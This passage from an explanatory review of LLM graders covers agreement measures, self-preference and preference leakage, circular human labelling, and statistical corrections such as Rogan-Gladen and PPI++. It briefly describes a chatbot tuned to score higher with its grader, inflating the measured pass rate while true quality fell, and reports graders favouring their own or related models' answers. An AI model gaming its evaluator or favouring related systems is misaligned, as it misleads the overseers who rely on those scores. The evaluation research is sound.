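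Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that adding more graders wouldn't close the gap with people, because averaging removes only the errors that graders don't share. Their figures support this better for linguistic acceptability than for hallucinations. They measured how well graders matched the average of two people, and how well a third person did. On linguistic acceptability, the correlation was about 0.25 for one grader, 0.38 for the average of five, and 0.43 for a person. On hallucinations, it was about 0.41 for five graders and 0.44 for a person, so little of the gap remained. On task quality, even two graders did slightly better than one person.

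#### Where consensus has helped

In *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), consensus was more useful. The method filters out criteria on which graders often disagree instead of rewriting them. On one benchmark, this raised kappa with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. Part of the gain may arise because the discarded criteria were harder to judge, leaving an easier test. The researchers also needed human labels to find out that the filter had worked.

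In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to tune a grader prompt at the financial company Nubank. The prompt checks whether a support chatbot mishandled the replacement of a bank card. Before tuning, many pairs of models hardly agreed when using it. Afterwards, kappa reached 0.745 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini and 0.950 between GPT-5 and o3. But GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on held-out conversations, measured against the majority verdict of three analysts, rose only from 77.8% to 82.0%.

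A kappa of 0.95 on balanced labels means two graders give the same verdict about 97.5% of the time. If each were right 82% of the time, they would both be wrong on about 17% of conversations. So the high kappa shows that the tuned prompt leaves models little room to interpret it differently, but it does not show that their shared interpretation is correct.

Gupta and colleagues have better evidence than Han and Kim that the consensus moved in the right direction, because their search used human labels and the analysts' written reasons. The size of the rise is less certain. They attribute one starting kappa of 0 to GPT-4.1 mini giving every test conversation the same verdict. On balanced labels, that would make it right about half the time, not 77.8%, so the kappa and the 77.8% probably come from different runs or prompts.

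The strongest support for Nubank's graders is that, among the chatbot versions the company deployed, those in which the graders found fewer failures tended to get higher customer satisfaction scores. The comparison included only about ten versions, and the company had used the graders to screen out unpromising ones. But customers gave their ratings independently of any model, so this check isn't circular.

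### One grader marking another

Checking a grader's written findings takes even longer than labelling answers, so some developers give that job to a second model, often called a meta-judge or meta-grader. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used one to evaluate graders that look for errors in AI agents' work. Experts had already listed the errors, and the meta-grader decided whether each grader had found them.

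Human reviewers judged that the grader for tool use had caught 96.9% of the listed errors, while the meta-grader's figure for the same prompts was 78.6%. If the reviewers were right, the grader had found most of the errors that the meta-grader counted as missed.

Jia and colleagues then used GEPA to tune the graders and measured the improvement with the meta-grader alone. They argue that this is fair because the same strict standard applies before and after tuning. That argument holds only if tuning doesn't change how the grader writes. A tuned prompt might make a grader describe each error more explicitly, and its descriptions would then pass a strict meta-grader more often even if people had already accepted the vaguer wording. One of the reported gains, from 52.4% to 76.2% on the quality of agents' plans, also rests on only 14 errors, of which the tuned grader found about three more on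 average. People could have reviewed the grader's output on those 14 errors before and after tuning.

The same study tuned some prompts only for consistency, rewarding those whose scores varied least between runs. Krippendorff's alpha between repeated runs of the plan grader rose from 0.628 to 0.814. Less random variation is useful, but a grader that gave every plan the same score would earn the highest possible reward.

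Wahi's LLM reviewer, which reads each proposed prompt edit, has a role similar to a meta-grader's. It approved six edits that then lowered the pass rate, one from 88.9% to 33.3%. The program ran the edited prompts, detected all six drops, and reversed the edits. But for some of Wahi's tasks, an LLM grader also decides whether an answer passes, so this final check can depend on a model too.

### Graders related to the system they grade

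A grader may share more errors with a system that uses the same underlying model. If a model has learned that an unsafe medicine is safe, it may recommend the medicine as a chatbot and then approve the recommendation as a grader. Researchers use the term self-preference for a grader's tendency to overrate its own outputs.

In 2024, Panickssery et al. found in experiments on news summaries that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). Other researchers suggested a simpler explanation, that models favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it.

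#### Current measurements

A model that prefers its own answers may simply write better ones. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, get around this by comparing different graders' rankings of the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. The measure is

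self-preference = average rank from the other seven models − rank from the answer's own model

On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. All eight ranked their own answers higher, by between 0.32 positions (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 (GPT-5.6 Sol). Based on the published figures, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, and the other models ranked them at about 4.7.

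Removing the rubric didn't reduce the effect, and revealing the models' names reduced it by only 0.09 positions. Hiding names is therefore a weak safeguard. The doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show which rankings were closer to expert opinion. GPT-5.6 Sol might have been right about some answers that the other models underrated.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that earlier studies greatly overstated self-preference. A model that can't answer a question may also be unable to judge answers to it, and may pick its own wrong answer for that reason. To test this, they replaced the grader's own wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 39.1%, only 6.8 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers.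 Across reproductions of four earlier studies, the grader's uncertainty about which answer was right accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

Uncertainty explains Ansari and colleagues' results less well. Random errors tend to pull rankings towards the middle, which would make a weak model seem to favour itself and a strong one seem to undervalue itself. That may account for the small effects in the two Qwen models, whose answers ranked last. But Claude Opus 5 wrote the highest-ranked answers and still placed them almost a full position higher than the other models did.

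The cause matters less if the shop only wants to know how many of its answers are wrong. A grader that accepts every chatbot's mistakes equally may still rank the chatbots fairly, but it will overstate how good each one is.

#### Models from the same family

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a similar preference between different models of the same family. They used four families of open-weight models, and no model graded its own answers. They compared how different graders treated the same family's answers, and found a preference of 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, and an average of 6.7 across the four families. Measuring how much more a grader supports its own family's answers than other families' answers gives 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi, mostly because Qwen's answers were better.

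Adjusting for human preferences didn't reduce the effect, although the two people who supplied them agreed only moderately with each other. Familiarity may explain part of the effect, because text from a grader's own model family was much more predictable to it. Adjusting for this predictability cut the estimated effect by 61%. These were older models, and their choices changed in more than half of the pairs when the answers were reordered, so the exact size of the effect may not apply to current graders.

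Not every study finds such a preference. Mukherjee and colleagues looked for one in health advice written by two model families that also served as graders, and detected none. But their graders' scores on this advice had little relation to people's scores.

#### Preference leakage

A grader can favour a system that learned from it, even if the two have different names. This is called preference leakage. Suppose the shop trains its chatbot on replies written by one model, then uses that model as the grader. The chatbot will pick up some of the model's style and mistakes, and the grader may reward both. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites evidence that graders favour such systems, and warns that agreement between a grader and a related system isn't independent verification.

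*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that handle both images and text. LLaVA-1.5 tended to favour its successors, which reuse parts of its training data and method. The study attributed the preference to this shared training but didn't isolate its effect from that of other similarities between the models.

Choosing a grader from a different family than the chatbot is a sensible precaution, and the shop should also ask which models wrote the chatbot's training data. These steps don't guarantee independence. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared graders' scores, the three most similar pairs each consisted of graders from different companies.

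### People who see the grader's verdict first

Human labels can become circular too. In *RITE*, people agreed with more of the grader's verdicts after reading its reasons. Jia and colleagues' reviewers could also see the graders' findings as they worked. They concluded that some apparent false alarms were real errors that the original experts had missed, so the graders were more precise than their scores suggested. This may well be true, but a model had already pointed out and explained those errors to the reviewers.

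Rechecking only the disagreements creates a further bias. Suppose the shop's staff review the 32 anchor answers on which they and the grader disagree, can see the grader's reasons, and change 8 labels to match its verdicts. Agreement rises from 84% to 88%. It couldn't have fallen, because nobody rechecked the 168 answers on which the grader and the labels already agreed, and some of those labels may also be wrong.

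The grader's flags can still help the staff find faulty labels. The staff should mix the disputed answers with a random sample of the others and relabel them all without seeing any verdicts. Some of the label changes will then lower the grader's agreement with the labels instead of raising it.

### Keeping an independent human sample

A common reply to these concerns is that human labels are scarce, and that models can usefully extend them if people label a separate sample as a check. This is statistically reasonable. If the shop had a model label 2,000 answers, the margin of error on the grader's agreement would be under 2 points, compared with 5 points for 200 human labels. But that margin accounts only for sampling error. If the grader repeats the labelling model's mistakes, measured agreement could be 94% when the true figure is 84%, and adding more model labels would narrow the margin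 without correcting the figure.

A large enough human sample can expose this error. With 60 human labels, the shop would measure the grader's agreement with a margin of about 9 points, so a 10-point overstatement would be barely noticeable, but it would be clear with 200 labels.

The sample also has to be independent of both models. Wahi used the engineers' scores for the same 15 directories to tune both the labelling model and the grader, which left no human scores for testing how well the labelling model labelled new code. Engineers' scores for even ten of the 39 other directories would have given a rough answer.

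The approach worked well in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' comparison of regexes with LLM graders, where human labels matched 97.5% of the model-written reference verdicts checked against them. An error rate of 2.5% can't seriously distort gaps of 20 points or more between grading methods, although it could reorder two methods that are a point apart. Those verdicts concerned questions with known answers, however. For qualities such as linguistic acceptability, Mukherjee and colleagues' results suggest that model labels would often fail the check, and the shop would then need people to do most of the labelling.

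Even labels that pass the check can leave a gap in the guide unnoticed. A model following the shop's original guide might have marked every reply like the one about the headphones SUPPORTED, and the staff would not have had the disagreement that led them to the rule about omitted conditions.

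## Correcting a grader's scores with labels kept out of tuning

Developers can use human labels that no model has influenced both to expose a grader's errors and to correct its overall scores. The correction estimates what share of the answers people would have passed, without changing any single verdict.

### Working back from the error rates

Suppose the shop's grader passes 60% of 10,000 new answers. The observed pass rate is the sum of the good answers the grader passes and the bad answers it passes:

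observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed this correction in 1978 for disease screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM graders. With the shop's sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.70, the true rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), or 50%, so the raw figure of 60% was 10 points too high. With these error rates, the raw figure is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above.

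If the staff estimate the two rates from the same answers they used to tune the prompt, overfitting biases the correction. They might get 0.95 and 0.90, which would make the corrected rate 0.50 / 0.85, or about 59%, and leave nearly all of the original error in place.

The corrected rate also needs an interval. Its variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + t² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)²

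where p is the observed rate on n new answers, t is the corrected rate, s₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ bad answers, and s₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ good ones. If the rates come from 60 unsupported and 140 supported answers that played no part in tuning, the 95% interval runs from 39% to 61%. Grading more new answers would hardly narrow it, because about 98% of the variance comes from the human labels.

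The overfitted rates from the 140 tuning and selection answers would give an interval of about 53% to 64%. This interval is half as wide and excludes the true value, so the overfitted result is wrong but looks more precise.

The intervals work well when the labels are sound. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with the shop's error rates, using 200 human labels and 1,000 new answers. Their intervals contained the true pass rate about 95% of the time, while ordinary intervals around the raw rate almost always missed it.

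### Impossible results

A grader with the shop's error rates should pass 30% of answers if all of them are bad and 90% if all of them are good, so its pass rate on any set should fall within that range. If it passes 95%, the formula returns a true rate of 108%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that such values mean the error rates and the observed rate are inconsistent.

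Too few labels can push corrected rates below zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a grader to check whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the paper estimated the grader's specificity from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

More labels won't fix the correction if the grader's error rates on the labelled items differ from those on the items it is scoring. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracy figures were above 100%, and 28 of those had confidence intervals entirely above 100%. The intervals already allowed for sampling error in the labels, so the more likely explanation is that the error rates differed between the two sets of items.

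A plausible corrected pass rate can be just as wrong. When the shop tuned its chatbot to score higher with the grader, the pass rate rose from 72% to 89%. Correcting both figures with the anchor set's error rates gives 70% before tuning and 98% after, although the true pass rate had fallen to 60%. The correction makes the false improvement larger because the grader's specificity was much lower on the tuned chatbot's answers.

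### Comparing two systems

The same problem arises when developers measure a grader's error rates on one system and apply them to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but raw scores from the grader, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3).

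The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma. The correction divides by J, so when J is small, any mismatch in the error rates causes a large error in the result. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful.

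Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system and checking whether the difference could be zero. A shared correction can pass this check and still misstate the gap between systems. On maths questions, the interval for the difference included zero, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were almost equal.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a correction that doesn't use the two error rates. The staff label a random sample of the new answers, measure how far the grader's pass rate on that sample is from their own, and subtract the difference:

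estimate = grader's rate on all new answers − (grader's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample)

Say the staff label 100 of the 10,000 new answers and pass 50. The grader passes 45 of those 50 and 15 of the others, so its rate on the sample is 60%. The estimate is 60 − (60 − 50), or 50%. The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(v_d/n + v_g/N)

Here v_d is the variance of the difference between the grader's verdict and the human label, and v_g is the variance of the grader's verdicts. n is the number of labelled answers, and N is the number of new ones. In the example, v_d is 0.19 and v_g is 0.24, so the margin is 8.6 points. Using the 100 labels alone would give a margin of 9.8 points.

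The method also works for numerical scores. If the grader marks every answer exactly one point too low, the correction removes the whole error without widening the interval. Only errors that vary from answer to answer widen it.

A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ, which controls how much the estimate relies on the grader:

estimate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all new answers − grader's rate on the sample)

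A λ of 0 ignores the grader, and a λ of 1 gives the original method. PPI++ picks the value that minimises the variance. When its error rates come from the same sample, the Rogan-Gladen correction is equivalent to setting λ to 1/J. The margins for the shop's 100 labels are as follows.

| Method | λ | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 9.8 |
| PPI++ | 0.625 | 7.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 8.6 |
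| Rogan-Gladen | 1.67 | 12.8 |

Rogan-Gladen does worst here, even worse than ignoring the grader. But it needs only the grader's error rates to stay the same, so the mix of good and bad answers can change. The other methods need labels from the population the grader is scoring. Suppose the staff skip the new labels and use the old anchor set, where people passed 70% and the grader 72%. Prediction-powered inference would subtract 2 points and give 58%, while Rogan-Gladen would give the correct 50%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. So the shop should use PPI++ if it can label a random sample of new answers, and Rogan-Gladen if it has only old anchors and good reason to think the grader's error rates still hold.

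Both methods need labels that were not used to tune the prompt. Angelopoulos and colleagues require the predictor, here the grader, to be independent of the labelled data. If the staff had tuned the prompt on those 100 answers and the grader's measured rates on them had been 0.95 and 0.90, the grader would seem to pass only 2.5 percentage points too many answers, and the estimate would be 57.5%.

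### How many labels a grader can save

In the example, PPI++ makes 100 labels as informative as 160. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can do better than PPI++ for pass-or-fail verdicts on randomly sampled answers. The largest possible multiplier is

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human labels. The number of new answers graded doesn't appear, so unlimited free grading can't raise the limit.

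They also proved that if the grader agrees with people no more often than the evaluated system succeeds, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the grader can at best double the value of each label. For example, if 5% of a chatbot's answers are bad and the grader is also wrong on 5% of answers, then in the best case it catches every bad answer, but half of its flags are false alarms and the multiplier is 1.9. If the shop's chatbot improved until 95% of its answers were supported, and the grader kept its present error rates, the multiplier would fall from 1.6 to 1.18.

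High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a grader will reduce the number of human labels needed. If 90% of answers are good, a grader that passes a random 90% of all answers agrees with people 82% of the time but saves no labels.

The limit rises above two when grading is easier than the task. A grader that makes half as many errors as the evaluated system has a limit of four. The shop's grader may benefit because it is given the policy document and only has to check one answer. In experiments with models from 2024, Dorner and colleagues found multipliers above two only when strong models graded much weaker ones.

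Later results mostly agree. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade one another, which gave 56 pairs of grader and graded model on each of two benchmarks. They calculated whether correcting the grader's scores would take fewer human labels than checking a random sample by hand. It would for six pairs on a text benchmark and for no pairs on a benchmark with images. The best pair was GPT-5.5 grading the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, with a multiplier of 1.45. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its scores would have taken four times as many labels as using human labels alone.

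These figures look worse than necessary because Choi and colleagues used a Rogan-Gladen correction. PPI++ with the best weight can't do worse than human labels alone, but it may not do noticeably better. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compared graders with workers' own judgements, the graders explained at most 8.5% of the variation in the workers' labels. Correction removed almost all of the average bias, but the estimates were no more precise than those from the workers' labels alone. A constant that used no grader input removed the bias about as well, so a small bias after correction isn't evidence that the grader is good.

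### Spending 200 labels

Every label that goes into tuning is one fewer for correction. Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, give a simple test for whether this is worthwhile. Tuning and then correcting beats using all the labels directly only if

R² > s/n

where R² is the share of the variation in human labels that the tuned model explains, s is the number of labels spent on tuning and n is the total. If the shop spends 140 of its 200 labels on tuning and selection, the grader has to explain more than 70% of the variation just to match 200 plain human labels.

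The tuned grader must be even more accurate to justify tuning if the untuned grader is already useful. The table assumes that half of the new answers are supported and that the shop corrects the pass rate with PPI++. The untuned grader is right on 80% of these answers. The last column shows the accuracy the tuned grader needs, with equal sensitivity and specificity, to match the 5.5-point margin the shop would get without tuning.

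| Labels for tuning and selection | Labels for audit and correction | Margin if tuning doesn't help | Accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 5.5 | – |
| 40 | 160 | 6.2 | 85% |
| 100 | 100 | 7.8 | 91% |
| 140 | 60 | 10.0 | 95% |

The audit and the correction can use the same labels, because both need only answers that weren't used to choose the prompt. If the staff draw these answers at random from new traffic, they can use one sample both to estimate the grader's error rates and to correct its scores.

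If the shop only wants to know how many of its chatbot's answers are supported, it should use few of its labels for tuning. About 40 are enough to find gaps in the rubric and choose between two or three handwritten prompts, which leaves 160 for the correction. An automated search would need many more selection labels to be reliable. It makes sense mainly when the grader has to flag individual answers or steer the chatbot, because correcting the average doesn't fix wrong verdicts on individual answers. In that case, 100 labels for tuning and selection and 100 for audit and correction is a reasonable compromise. The original split of 80, 60 and 60 leaves too few for audit and correction.

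Ye and colleagues tuned model weights rather than prompts. On wine reviews, their method needed 48% to 54% fewer labels than a plain average of human ratings. With very few labels, prompting followed by correction did better than fine-tuning. They also show that as the total number of labels grows, the best share to use for tuning never grows and usually shrinks.

The staff should keep the old prompt unless the new one also does better on the audit labels. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) followed this rule while tuning graders of AI-written clinical notes. One candidate prompt gained 5.2 points on the selection split, with 8 wins and 3 losses, but the gain disappeared on held-out notes, so the researchers kept the original.

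Choosing which answers to label can also reduce error without any correction. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence, then sampled from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error in estimated accuracy was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Taking equal numbers from every group raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers fell into a few large groups.

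### Splitting once or cross-fitting

A single split uses each label for only one purpose. Cross-fitting lets every label serve both tuning and correction, without any prompt being tested on answers that shaped it. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe the version for this kind of correction. In the shop, it would work as follows:

1. Draw 200 new answers at random, label them and divide them into five groups of 40.
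2. Set one group aside and run the whole tuning process, including selection, on the other 160.
3. Grade the 40 answers with the resulting prompt and record how far its verdicts are from the labels.
4. Repeat this for each group, which produces five prompts and an out-of-sample error for all 200 answers.
5. Grade the 10,000 new answers with all five prompts, average the pass rates, and subtract the average error from step 3.

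The estimate is unbiased because each prompt's scores are corrected only with labels that were not used to tune that prompt. If the tuned prompts were right on 91% of answers, splitting the labels once into equal halves for tuning and correction would give a margin of error of about 5.5 points, while cross-fitting would give about 4.0.

*Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement* (2026) compared ways of using 200 labels to adjust a model's confidence, which is a different task from grading. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.332 when the same labels served both steps, 0.096 with an even split and 0.076 with five-fold cross-fitting. Most of the improvement therefore came from separating the labels, and the choice of method made a smaller difference.

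Cross-fitting has practical drawbacks for prompt search. The shop would have to run five searches and grade every new answer five times. The intervals also rely on the five graders behaving much alike, an assumption that *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) states formally. But separate searches can end in quite different prompts. The shop would finish with a good estimate of its pass rate but no unused labels for auditing any single prompt it wants to keep.

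A single split is therefore better for a prompt that will stay in use for months. Cross-fitting suits settings that are easy to refit, such as a cut-off. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) used a cut-off to decide which claims to send from a cheap checker to a more expensive LLM grader. Choosing and scoring the cut-off on the same claims overstated accuracy by 1.72 points and gave a cost of $1.62 per thousand claims, compared with $2.92 under cross-fitting.

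### What a report should state

Fiedler asks authors to state whether a score is raw or corrected, name the correction method, and describe the labels it relies on. They should also report sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals, and say which sources of randomness each interval covers. When comparing systems, they should include the difference in J between them. If these figures are poor, they should weaken their claim rather than search for a method that gives a better result. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) adds that papers should state whether the LLM graded other models' outputs, labelled human-written text, or did both.

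A report should include both false positives and false negatives, because they can cancel out. The grader in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these 24 errors moved the overall rate by only 4 points. The paper also discloses that its labelling form displayed the grader's verdict, which readers need to know.

For a tuned grader, readers also need the history of the prompt: how many candidates the developers tried, which labels they used to write and choose among them, and whether anyone looked at the audit labels earlier. The shop's report could read:

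"The grader passed 60% of 10,000 answers from June. We froze its prompt on 31 May, after comparing three candidate prompts on 40 labelled answers. Two employees then labelled 160 random June answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader passed 72 of the 80 answers they labelled supported (sensitivity 0.90) and failed 56 of the 80 they labelled unsupported (specificity 0.70). After correction with PPI++, we estimate that 50% of the answers were supported (95% interval 44% to 56%). These error rates apply only to the current chatbot."
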